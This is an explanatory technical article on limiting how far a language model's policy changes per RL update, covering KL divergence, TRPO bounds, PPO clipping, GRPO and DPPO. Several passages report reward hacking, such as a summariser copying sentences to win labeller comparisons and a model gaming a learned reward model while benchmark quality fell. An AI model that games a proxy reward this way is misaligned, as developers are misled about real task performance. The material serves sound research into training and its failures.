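# Limiting how far a model may change in one update: stability, improvement and the gaming of evaluations

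## What is being limited when a model may not change too much at once?

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further to follow instructions, solve problems or write code. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each output a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers often restrict how far the model's behaviour may move during this training. Some restrictions apply to a single round of training and others to the whole run, and they exist for different reasons.

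### Policies, rewards and gaming

Reinforcement learning treats a model as a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) uses this definition for decision-making agents in general. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies it to text, where the situation is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The *reward* is a single number given once the response is finished.

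In each round of training, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt and the scorer rates them. A common method compares each response's score with the average for its prompt, then raises the probability of the tokens in responses that scored above average and lowers it for those that scored below. The adjusted policy writes the next batch.

The score in this loop is nearly always a stand-in for what the developer wants, such as an accurate summary or a program that works. Training maximises a *proxy reward* that is easier to compute. It may be the output of a *reward model* (a second network that predicts which responses people prefer), the result of a test suite, or the verdict of a judge. The *true reward* is how well the output does the intended task. Nobody can compute it directly, so experiments approximate it with a stronger, independent measure. *Gaming*, which the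 technical literature calls reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors rather than by doing the task better.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early case from OpenAI. Labellers picked the best of four summaries, and the researchers fitted a reward model to 60,000 such choices and trained GPT-2 to score well on it. The resulting models copied whole sentences from the article and skipped the irrelevant opening. Labellers preferred the results to reference summaries written by people, but not to a baseline that repeats an article's first three sentences. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying, and suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick check of accuracy. If so, copying helped the model win comparisons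 whether or not it made a good summary.

### Measuring a change in behaviour

To limit a change one needs a measure of it. The usual choice is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For two models that give probabilities $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ to each output $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

In practice, an algorithm estimates the KL divergence by sampling outputs from $P$ and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under $P$ to its probability under $Q$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero only when the two models behave identically. As Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, what practitioners call the "KL distance" is not a distance in the mathematical sense. For one thing, swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value.

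*Total variation* is easier to interpret. It is half the sum of the absolute differences,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|,$$

and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any one set of outputs. If the total variation between two policies is 0.05, no category of output, however one draws it, can have become more than five percentage points more common or less common.

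*Pinsker's inequality* links the two:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)}.$$

Limiting KL in either direction therefore also limits total variation. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) uses a weaker version of the inequality, without the factor of one half. Limiting total variation does not limit KL, because a small shift of probability towards outputs that were almost impossible before can produce a large KL. The inequality is also uninformative above 2 nats, where the right-hand side exceeds 1, the maximum total variation.

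Take a model that gives two answers to a question, A and B, half the time each. After an update it gives A 80% of the time. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{old}) = 0.8 \ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.193 \text{ nats},$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{new}) = 0.5 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 0.223 \text{ nats},$$

and the total variation is 0.30. Pinsker's inequality gives a ceiling of 0.31 from the smaller KL figure, so here it is nearly exact.

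The two directions are close in this example because both answers stay common. They separate when one of the answers is rare:

| Probabilities of A and B | KL(new ‖ old) | KL(old ‖ new) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 becomes 80/20 | 0.193 | 0.223 | 0.30 |
| 99.9/0.1 becomes 50/50 | 2.76 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 50/50 becomes 99.9/0.1 | 0.69 | 2.76 | 0.50 |

KL(new ‖ old) is large when the new model often does something that the old one almost never did, while KL(old ‖ new) is large when the new model almost never does something that the old one did often. Penalties for leaving a reference model normally use KL(new ‖ old), but Schulman and colleagues used KL(old ‖ new) to limit each update. For very small changes the choice hardly matters, because the two values are nearly equal.

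### Tokens and whole responses

A language model's response may run to thousands of tokens, and a KL figure means little until one knows whether it refers to a token or to the response. Because the probability of a response is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and the divergence adds up along the text:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{response}}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{old}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{new}} \left[\, \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(\text{new}(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \text{old}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) \right].$$

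Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the first $t-1$ tokens of the new model's response $y$. The formula compares the two models at each token of $y$ and sums the results.

Suppose that a training log shows an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token. By Pinsker's inequality, a token with that divergence has a total variation of at most about 0.07, which is small. Over a response of 1,000 tokens, however, the divergence adds up to 10 nats. A typical response from the new model is then about 22,000 times as probable under the new model as under the old one, and Pinsker's inequality no longer limits the total variation over whole responses. The average also doesn't show how the divergence is spread across tokens. The same 10 nats can come from a thousand slight shifts in wording or from a handful of tokens at which the model now makes a different decision.

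Text length matters just as much when comparing experiments. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 8 nats on continuations of 24 tokens, or a third of a nat per token. Over 1,000 tokens, the same 8 nats would be 0.008 nats per token.

### Closeness to the previous policy and closeness to a reference model

All of these measure the change between two models but don't specify which two. Developers compare the model in training with two different earlier models, and people often confuse the resulting limits.

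One is the *previous policy*, the version that generated the current batch of training samples. The algorithm has to evaluate a changed policy using text from the previous one, and this evaluation becomes less accurate as the two move apart. The *trust region* is the set of policies close enough to the previous one for estimates made from its samples to remain reliable. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the method of Schulman and colleagues, maximises the estimated reward in each round subject to a cap on the average KL(old ‖ new), which they set at 0.01 in their experiments with simulated robots. The theory behind the cap guarantees improvement under conditions that practical versions only approximate. Qi and colleagues give two further reasons why language models need such control. Training systems commonly use one batch for several updates in a row, and the software that generates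 text can assign slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model, even when both use the same weights.

The other predecessor is a *reference model*, a fixed earlier version from which developers measure total drift. According to Lambert it is most often the instruction-tuned model, though it can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Here the usual tool is a *KL penalty*, a term subtracted from the reward:

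$$\text{reward used in training} = \text{proxy reward} - \beta \,\ln\frac{\text{new}(y \mid x)}{\text{reference}(y \mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, and the weight $\beta$ (beta) sets how much each nat of drift costs. The purpose, for Ziegler and colleagues, was partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores were still valid, and partly to keep the text coherent and on topic. A penalty puts a price on drift and no ceiling. Their runs with the same beta and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which is why they took to adjusting beta during training to steer towards a target.

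Neither limit can replace the other. The trust region is set around the previous policy, so it moves with every update. Five updates, each within a cap of 0.01 nats, can take the 50/50 model above to 80/20, and eleven can take it past 99/1. A limit on each update therefore barely limits where a run of several hundred updates ends up. If the 50/50 model is instead the reference and the current policy is at 80/20, an update that flips it to 20/80 leaves the divergence from the reference unchanged at 0.193 nats, but the divergence from the previous policy is 0.83 nats, more than eighty times the cap. Ziegler and colleagues used both kinds of control, combining the KL penalty with PPO, a training algorithm that restrains each update.

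The literature uses the term "trust region" inconsistently. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) defines a trust region as a penalty for diverging from "a fixed reference policy" and then names the previous policy as the typical choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses "trust-region penalty" for the penalty on moving away from the reference policy, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. *OR Else* (2026) distinguishes a frozen reference policy and its beta from TRPO's constraint on each update. The loose usage is understandable, since the algebra is almost the same in both cases. But a claim that some method "keeps the model close" is hard to assess without knowing which model it is kept close to and when that model is replaced.

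### Limits that do not bound behaviour

A developer can also restrict how far the model's weights move, lower the learning rate (which scales the size of each weight change), or stop after fewer steps. These methods tend to reduce drift, but they don't directly bound the change in behaviour, because weight changes of the same size can affect behaviour very differently.

Suppose a single weight $w$ decides between A and B, with the probability of A equal to $1/(1+e^{-w})$. Going from 50/50 to 80/20 takes $w$ from 0 to about 1.39. Starting from $w = 10$, an increase of the same size only moves the probability of A from 99.995% to 99.999%. If the network multiplied the weight by 100 before using it, an increase of about 0.014 would be enough to go from 50/50 to 80/20. Under a cap on the distance between old and new weights, the first two changes would count as equal and the third as 100 times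 smaller, even though the first and third have the same effect on the model's behavior and the second has almost none.

Kakade (2001) objected in *A Natural Policy Gradient* that ordinary gradient steps depend on the arbitrary units used to write the parameters. The proposed remedy, the natural gradient, measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities of actions. Kakade reported that on a simple control problem it reached a given score about a thousand times sooner than the ordinary gradient. Schulman and colleagues later showed that replacing their cap on KL with a cap on the distance between weights gives the ordinary policy gradient.

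### How the two limits came into use

Limiting each step is an older idea than penalising divergence from a fixed reference. A year after the natural gradient, Kakade and Langford proposed conservative policy iteration, which mixes a small share of an improved policy into the current one, and proved a lower bound on the resulting gain. In 2015, TRPO extended the bound from mixtures to policies in general and turned it into a practical algorithm for neural networks, tested on simulated walking robots and Atari games. Soon afterwards, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied a fixed reference to sequence models. *Sequence Tutor* trained networks to write melodies and molecular formulas while penalising divergence from a frozen pretrained copy, and contrasted this with an earlier method that used the previous iteration's policy as the reference. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty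 to a pretrained language model trained on human preferences. That combination developed into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind instruction-following chat models. Much current training replaces the reward model with a *verifier*, an automatic check such as unit tests or an answer key that accepts or rejects an output, and *TROLL* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on preferences or verifiable rewards as the standard approach. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use the reference penalty as of 2026, while *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several recent projects that performed better without a KL term.

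## Why should a small step make a policy better and not worse?

Estimates made from the previous policy's samples lose accuracy as the new policy moves away from it, because a policy that acts differently also ends up in different situations. The samples contain little information about situations that the previous policy rarely reached. Kakade and Langford began a line of theory that quantifies this error and uses it to calculate how small a step must be to guarantee that the expected reward does not fall.

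### An estimate made in the wrong situations

Suppose a model writes a program in which exactly one of two lines must add 1 to an index. The reward is 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. The previous policy adds the 1 on each line with probability 10%, independently, so 18% of its programs work. In this example, training can change only that probability, which stays the same for both lines.

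In the samples, programs that add the 1 on a given line work 90% of the time, because the other line usually leaves it out, and programs that don't add it there work only 10% of the time. Raising the probability of adding it by $D$ on one line would therefore raise the success rate by $0.8D$, and doing so on both lines should raise it by $1.6D$. This estimate fails for a large enough step, because a policy that always adds the 1 on both lines never writes a working program.

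The theory describes this with *advantages*. The advantage of an action $a$ in a situation $s$ is

$$A_{\text{old}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) - V_{\text{old}}(s),$$

where $V_{\text{old}}(s)$ is the reward that the previous policy can expect from $s$ onwards, and $Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)$ is the expected reward if it takes $a$ first and then carries on as usual. On the first line, adding the 1 has an advantage of $0.90 - 0.18 = 0.72$. On the second line it has an advantage of $+0.90$ if the first line left the 1 out, and $-0.90$ if the first line already added it.

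Write $J$ for a policy's expected total reward. The *performance difference identity* of Kakade and Langford is

$$J(\text{new}) - J(\text{old}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and equals 1 in the example. The identity is exact for steps of any size because the intermediate values cancel. An advantage is the expected value of the immediate reward plus $\gamma V_{\text{old}}$ of the next situation, minus $V_{\text{old}}$ of the present one. If we add up the advantages along a path, each intermediate $V_{\text{old}}$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus. This leaves everything the new policy earned, minus what the previous policy could expect at the start.

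The trouble is that the expectation runs over situations that the *new* policy visits. The algorithm has samples only from the previous one, so it uses those situations instead:

$$L(\text{new}) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \text{old}}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{new}(\cdot \mid s_t)}\big[A_{\text{old}}(s_t,a)\big].$$

This is the *estimated gain*. In the example, the error arises on the second line, where the change loses $D$ if the first line already added the 1 and gains $D$ otherwise. The first line adds the 1 in 10% of the previous policy's programs, but in a share of $0.1 + D$ of the new policy's programs. With the new policy's shares, the total gain is $1.6D - 2D^2$ instead of $1.6D$.

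| Increase in probability, $D$ | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.0158 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | −0.18 |

For small steps the two columns nearly agree because the estimate is correct to first order, meaning that at the previous policy it has the same value and slope as the true gain. *Safe Policy Iteration* says that one policy's action values predict another policy's performance well when the two reach similar situations, as similar policies do. Schulman and colleagues point out that a sufficiently small step that raises the estimate therefore also raises the reward, but this does not establish how small the step must be.

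### Mixing in a little of a better policy

Classical *policy iteration* switches fully to the action with the highest advantage in every situation, instead of taking a small step. This is safe if the advantages are exact, because every term in the identity is then zero or positive. But if they are estimated, some situations will almost unavoidably have a negative term, and a full switch can send the policy straight into those situations. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that approximation errors can make the method oscillate or diverge even with unlimited data.

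Conservative policy iteration moves only part of the way. It finds a policy that looks better by the estimate, and mixes a share $\alpha$ of it into the previous one:

$$\text{new}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\text{old}(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\text{better}(a \mid s).$$

The estimated gain is proportional to $\alpha$, say $\alpha G$. In the simplified form that Schulman and colleagues give, the error is at most $c\,\alpha^2$, with

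$$c = \frac{2\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest expected advantage, positive or negative, that the better policy has in any situation. So the true gain is at least $\alpha G - c\alpha^2$. If $G$ is positive, this is positive for every $\alpha$ below $G/c$, and it peaks at $\alpha = G/2c$ with a certain gain of $G^2/4c$ (provided that this $\alpha$ is no greater than 1). Halving a step halves the expected benefit but quarters the possible harm, and that is really the whole reason why small steps are safer.

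Mixtures are hard to use with neural networks, though. Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their output probabilities, so an exact mixture has to keep both networks, and after a hundred rounds it would contain 101 networks. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration*, no version of the method for neural networks yet keeps its guarantee at each step.

### A bound for any change of policy

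The contribution of Schulman and colleagues was to drop the mixture and bound the error for any two policies. Let $D$ be the largest total variation between them in any situation. Then

$$J(\text{new}) - J(\text{old}) \;\ge\; L(\text{new}) - \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the largest absolute advantage of any single action in any situation.

One of their proofs explains the square. In it, both policies draw their actions with the same random numbers, arranged so that they choose the same action as often as possible. In each situation they then agree with probability at least $1-D$. They face the same situations up to their first disagreement, and the estimate correctly counts the gain or loss from that disagreement. The estimate can be wrong only on paths where they disagree at least twice, and the probability of any particular pair of disagreements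 is of the order of $D^2$. In the two-line program, these are the cases where the change adds a 1 on both lines.

Taking the largest total variation anywhere is pessimistic, because a policy might change a lot in one situation that hardly ever comes up. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a sharper bound that uses an average (as *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) had done shortly before):

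$$J(\text{new}) - J(\text{old}) \;\ge\; L(\text{new}) - \frac{2\gamma\epsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{old}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\text{new},\text{old} \mid s)\big].$$

Here $\epsilon'$ is the largest absolute value, in any situation, of the new policy's expected advantage. The penalty shrinks faster than linearly with the change, because $\epsilon'$ shrinks too. The previous policy's expected advantage is zero in every situation, so a policy close to it can't have a large one, and $\epsilon'$ is at most $2D\epsilon$. Substituting this bound and replacing the average change with the maximum gives the earlier penalty, with its $D^2$.

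Either bound gives a training rule. Let $M$ be the right-hand side, which is the guaranteed gain. If the policy doesn't change, the estimate and the penalty are both zero, so $M = 0$. An algorithm that picks the policy with the largest $M$ must therefore end up with $M \ge 0$, and since the true gain is at least $M$, the expected reward cannot fall. The algorithm doesn't need to find the largest $M$, since any policy with $M \ge 0$ will do. Repeating this step gives a sequence of policies whose expected reward never decreases, although the argument doesn't show that the sequence reaches the best possible policy.

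The argument needs exact advantages and a maximum over all situations, including those that never occurred in the samples. Sampling error breaks the argument, because an update can have a positive estimated $M$ and a negative real one. Schulman and colleagues left this error out of their theorem for simplicity, noting that Kakade and Langford had included it in theirs.

### What TRPO does in practice

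Training would be impractically slow if it followed the theorem exactly. In the robot experiments of Schulman and colleagues, the discount factor was 0.99, which gives the penalty on the largest KL divergence a coefficient of $39{,}600\,\epsilon$ per nat. The steps that maximise $M$ are then tiny. TRPO therefore caps the KL divergence instead of penalising it, and it caps the average because a separate constraint for every possible situation would be unmanageable. One update goes as follows.

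1. The current policy acts for a while, and the algorithm estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it.
2. It approximates the estimated gain by a straight line in the weights, and the average KL divergence by a quadratic function, $\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$. Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights and $F$, the *Fisher information matrix*, describes how strongly each combination of weight changes affects the policy's probabilities.
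3. It solves $F s = g$ for the direction $s$, where $g$ is the gradient of the estimated gain. The matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so TRPO never writes it out. It uses an iterative method (ten iterations were enough) that needs only products of $F$ with a vector.
4. It scales the step so that the quadratic approximation just reaches the cap $\delta$, which gives a length of $\sqrt{2\delta / s^{\top} F s}$ times $s$.
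5. It then checks the actual estimated gain and the actual average divergence, and shrinks the step until the first has improved and the second is within the cap. This is the *line search*. Without it, the algorithm occasionally took a large step that ruined the policy.

The natural gradient is based on the same quadratic approximation. TRPO replaces its fixed step-size coefficient with a fixed cap on how far the policy may change, and adds the check at the end.

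After these changes, the guarantee that remains is true but uninformative at the settings people actually used. Achiam and colleagues proved that an exact version of the capped update loses at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\epsilon'/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon'$ with a cap of 0.01 nats and a discount factor of 0.99. But the performance difference identity already implies that no update can lose more than $\epsilon'/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\,\epsilon'$. The cap would have to be about 200 times smaller for the bound to rule anything out.

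Averaging weakens the cap further, since an average of 0.01 nats permits a change of 1 nat in one situation out of a hundred. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that no limit on the average, however strict, implies a limit on the maximum, because the large change can occur in an arbitrarily rare situation.

The case for TRPO as an algorithm rests on experiments. Schulman and colleagues trained policies of 364 to 8,206 weights to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, and TRPO learned all three gaits. The natural gradient with a fixed coefficient learned cart-pole balancing and swimming but never got the hopper or the walker to move forward. Only the balancing task was small enough to try capping the maximum divergence, which led to slightly slower learning than capping the average but otherwise similar results. In one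 run on each of seven Atari games, TRPO beat the deep Q-learning results of the time on four games and a method based on tree search on none. These results support the claim that a cap on divergence keeps training steady where a fixed coefficient fails, but the experiments didn't test whether every update improved the policy.

### The same bound for long text

Training on text usually has no discounting, so the first token of a response matters as much as the last. With $\gamma = 1$ the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is infinite and the bounds above become meaningless. Qi and colleagues derived a replacement for responses of at most $T$ tokens:

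$$J(\text{new}) - J(\text{old}) \;\ge\; L(\text{new}) - 2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D^2,$$

where $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward and $D$ is the largest total variation at any single token, in any context. A response of $T$ tokens contains $T(T-1)/2$ pairs of tokens, and the penalty allows $4\xi D^2$ for each pair, in line with the earlier point that errors need two disagreements.

For the two-line program, counting each line as one token, $T = 2$ and the penalty is $4D^2$, twice the actual error. The certain gain $1.6D - 4D^2$ is largest at $D = 0.2$, so a cautious algorithm would raise the probability of adding the 1 from 10% to 30%, then to 40%, then to 45%, halving the distance to the best value of 50% each time. The success rate goes from 18% to 42%, 48% and 49.5%. The only drawback of caution here is that it takes a few extra rounds.

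Real responses are much longer. If $T = 1{,}000$ and rewards are between 0 and 1, then $\xi = 1$ and the penalty is $1{,}998{,}000\,D^2$.

- With $D = 0.001$, the penalty is about 2.0. No update can gain more than 1, so the theorem cannot certify any improvement, even though no token's probability has moved by more than a tenth of a percentage point.
- With $D = 0.0001$, the penalty is about 0.02. The estimated gain can be at most $T \times D = 0.1$ here, so the theorem can certify an improvement of up to about 0.08.

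Pinsker's inequality guarantees $D \le 0.0001$ only if the KL divergence at every token stays below 0.00000002 nats, half a million times less than the cap in the robot experiments. The constants can be improved, for example by subtracting one half from every reward, which halves the penalty without changing any comparison between policies. But the penalty still grows with the square of the response length, and doubling the length halves the permitted change at each token.

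Li and colleagues give an example with a longer response of 4,096 tokens. If the KL divergence is at most 0.0001 nats at each token, the classical bound on the error is 1,677, against a maximum reward of 1. The classical bound is loose partly because it adds up the probability of an earlier disagreement token by token and lets the sum exceed 1. They also derived tighter bounds, some of which grow only in proportion to $T$. If the divergence over the whole response is also assumed to be only 0.01 nats, the best of these bounds is 8.2, or 4.1 with separate figures for total variation. Both are still several times the largest possible gain.

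Qi and colleagues also prove a version based on an average, with the penalty

$$4\,\xi\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{old}}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{TV}(\text{new},\text{old} \mid s_t)\right],$$

which is four times the largest reward times the total variation added up over a typical response. It avoids the factor $T^2$, and they recommend it for long responses. How the two penalties compare depends on where the change occurs (for $T = 1{,}000$ and $\xi = 1$):

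| Change in the policy | Penalty from the maximum | Penalty from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Every token by 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Every token by 0.001 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Every token by 0.01 | 200 | 40 |
| One token per response by 0.01, the rest unchanged | 200 | 0.04 |

The average version is useful in the last row. If an update has a positive estimated gain and changes only an occasional token, it can lose at most 0.04. This limits the damage but never guarantees improvement. By definition, the estimated gain cannot exceed $2\xi$ times the summed total variation, and the penalty is $4\xi$ times the same sum. The right-hand side is therefore negative for every update that changes anything in the sampled contexts, and an algorithm that maximised it would leave the policy where it was. The average bound of Achiam and colleagues avoids this problem because its penalty contains the factor $\epsilon'$,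 which itself shrinks with the step.

Even so, researchers still use the theorem. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from it. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) restate TRPO for text with a cap on the summed total variation. They add that TRPO's second-order calculations require too much computation for large models, so developers use PPO and later methods that only approximate the cap. For language models, the bound is best read as an explanation of which quantities matter (the size of the change at each token and the length of the response), not as a guarantee for any particular training run.

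### Which reward the guarantee covers

If a developer did meet every condition, with exact advantages and a small enough $D$, the update would be certain not to lower $J$, the expected value of whatever reward the algorithm optimises. The proofs use only the reward's largest size, so they apply equally to a reward unrelated to quality, such as a count of exclamation marks.

In practice $J$ is the proxy reward. Suppose the test for the two-line program is faulty and also accepts a program that just prints the expected answer. Printing the answer then has a positive advantage, so the theorem guarantees that a small enough step towards it will increase $J$, whether or not the model gets better at indexing.

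Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter chat model against a learned reward model with a trust-region method. The proxy reward rose from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450, but checkpoints after step 150 did worse on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark of open-ended answers. The researchers attributed this to gaming and reported the checkpoint from step 150. Their limit on each update was far looser than the theorem requires, so the run doesn't test the theorem. A stricter limit would have made a steady rise in the proxy reward more certain, but the theorem gives no reason to expect better benchmark results.

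A small step protects the true reward only against sudden loss. If no token's total variation exceeds $D$, one update can change the expected value of any reward between 0 and 1 by at most $T \times D$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. For 1,000 tokens and $D = 0.0001$, this limit is 0.1. Ten such updates could in principle take the true reward from 1 to 0 while the proxy reward rises each time.

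Achiam and colleagues used the same inequality to control quantities other than the reward. The developer defines cost functions, such as one for a robot entering an unsafe area, and sets a limit for each. The theory then bounds how far an update can overshoot those limits. The method can't be applied to the true reward in this way, because the developer must be able to compute each cost from the samples and cannot compute the true reward.

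## How is the step limit enforced in language models, and does it hold?

Most developers of language models use *ratio clipping* instead of TRPO's cap on divergence because it takes less computation. The rule applies to each sampled token separately and comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017. It removes the incentive to push a token's probability further outside a set range, but it doesn't keep the probability inside that range.

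### PPO's clipped objective

For each sampled token $y_t$, PPO computes the ratio of its new probability to its old one,

$$r_t = \frac{\text{new}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\text{old}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

and then maximises the average over the sampled responses of

$$\sum_t \min\big(r_t A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\kappa,\, 1+\kappa)\,A_t\big).$$

Here $A_t$ is the token's estimated advantage and $\kappa$ is the clip range, usually 0.2.

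- The term $r_t A_t$ is the token's contribution to the estimated gain. Multiplying by the ratio corrects for the fact that the previous policy, and not the new one, chose the token.
- The clip function replaces any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8. Outside the range its value is constant, so a further change in the policy no longer affects it.
- The minimum takes the smaller of the two, so clipping can make an update look worse but never better.

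Four cases cover everything that can happen outside the range:

| Advantage | Ratio | Value PPO uses | Effect on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 (clipped) | None |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Pushes it up |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.8 (clipped) | None |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | Pushes it down |

PPO ignores a token only if its probability has already moved too far in the direction that increases the reward. If the probability has moved the wrong way, PPO still uses the token to correct it.

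The ratio can still pass the clipping limit. Suppose the single weight $w$ from the first section starts at 0, so that the probability of A, $1/(1+e^{-w})$, is 50%, and the model samples A with an advantage of 1. The slope of the objective at $w = 0$ is 0.5, so a learning rate of 2 moves $w$ to 1 and the probability of A to 73%. The ratio is now 1.46. Clipping did not affect this step because the ratio was 1 when the algorithm computed the gradient, and clipping does not bring the probability back to the 60% limit afterwards. In a real network, all tokens share the same weights, so updates for other tokens can also push a clipped token's ratio further past the limit.

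Yao and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Wang, He and Tan, *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, for the conclusion that clipping neither strictly bounds the ratio nor enforces a definite limit on divergence. Training logs also show this, since PPO clips a token only when its ratio is already outside the range. When Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with clipping, they found many tokens at step 50 with ratios above 1.28 or below 0.8. Developers often monitor the fraction of tokens that are clipped. Each of these tokens has exceeded the limit, but the fraction undercounts violations because it leaves out tokens that went too far in the wrong direction.

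PPO also has a less common variant that replaces clipping with a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the previous policy, and adjusts the penalty's weight after each round. The weight doubles if the measured divergence is more than 1.5 times a target, and halves if it is less than the target divided by 1.5. This doesn't bound the divergence either, because the weight changes only after the policy has moved. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted their penalty weight, beta, in a similar way, but towards a target distance from the reference model.

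Many language models now train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a 2024 method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. PPO normally trains a second network to estimate advantages. GRPO instead subtracts the prompt's average reward from each response's reward, as described in the first section, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the rewards. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same value. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, writes out both objectives and shows that GRPO then applies PPO's clipping rule unchanged, so any problem with clipping also applies to GRPO.

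### Rare and common tokens

A ratio measures relative change, while total variation measures how much probability has moved. Qi and colleagues argue that this makes clipping unsuitable for language models, which choose among a very large number of possible tokens, most of them improbable. Their example has two tokens:

- One goes from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, so PPO clips it, although less than 0.01 of probability has moved.
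- The other falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.81, so it can pass, although 0.19 of probability has moved.

The average of $|r_t - 1|$ over tokens drawn from the previous policy is exactly twice the total variation. But PPO tests each token separately, which amounts to estimating that average from a single draw, and the estimate is extremely noisy for rare tokens. Rare tokens come up often enough for this to matter. Yao and colleagues found that 7.8% of the tokens sampled from a 30-billion-parameter model had a probability of 0.01 or less.

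Qi and colleagues propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which keeps PPO's one-sided logic but replaces the test. It drops a token's gradient if the update would push the token further from its old probability *and* the estimated divergence at that position already exceeds a threshold $\delta$. Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary would take too much memory, so the simplest version treats the choice as binary (the sampled token or anything else). Total variation is then just the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. The table shows how far a token can move before each rule drops its gradient, with the usual clip range and the thresholds from the experiments:

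| Change | Clipping, 0.8 to 1.2 | DPPO, TV 0.15 | DPPO, TV 0.20 | DPPO, KL 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise from 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Rise from 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Fall from 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Fall from 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The binary estimate can miss changes among the other tokens. If the sampled token's probability stays at 0.1 while two other tokens swap probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the estimate is zero but the true total variation is 0.7. A second version of DPPO therefore tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately. In one training run, these covered 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps. The two versions performed about equally well, so the researchers recommend the binary one.

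### How DPPO performed

Qi and colleagues first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy on these problems, so failure is easy to recognise. DPPO came close, but training with no limit on how far the policy could change collapsed, despite the very small learning rates that are normal for language models.

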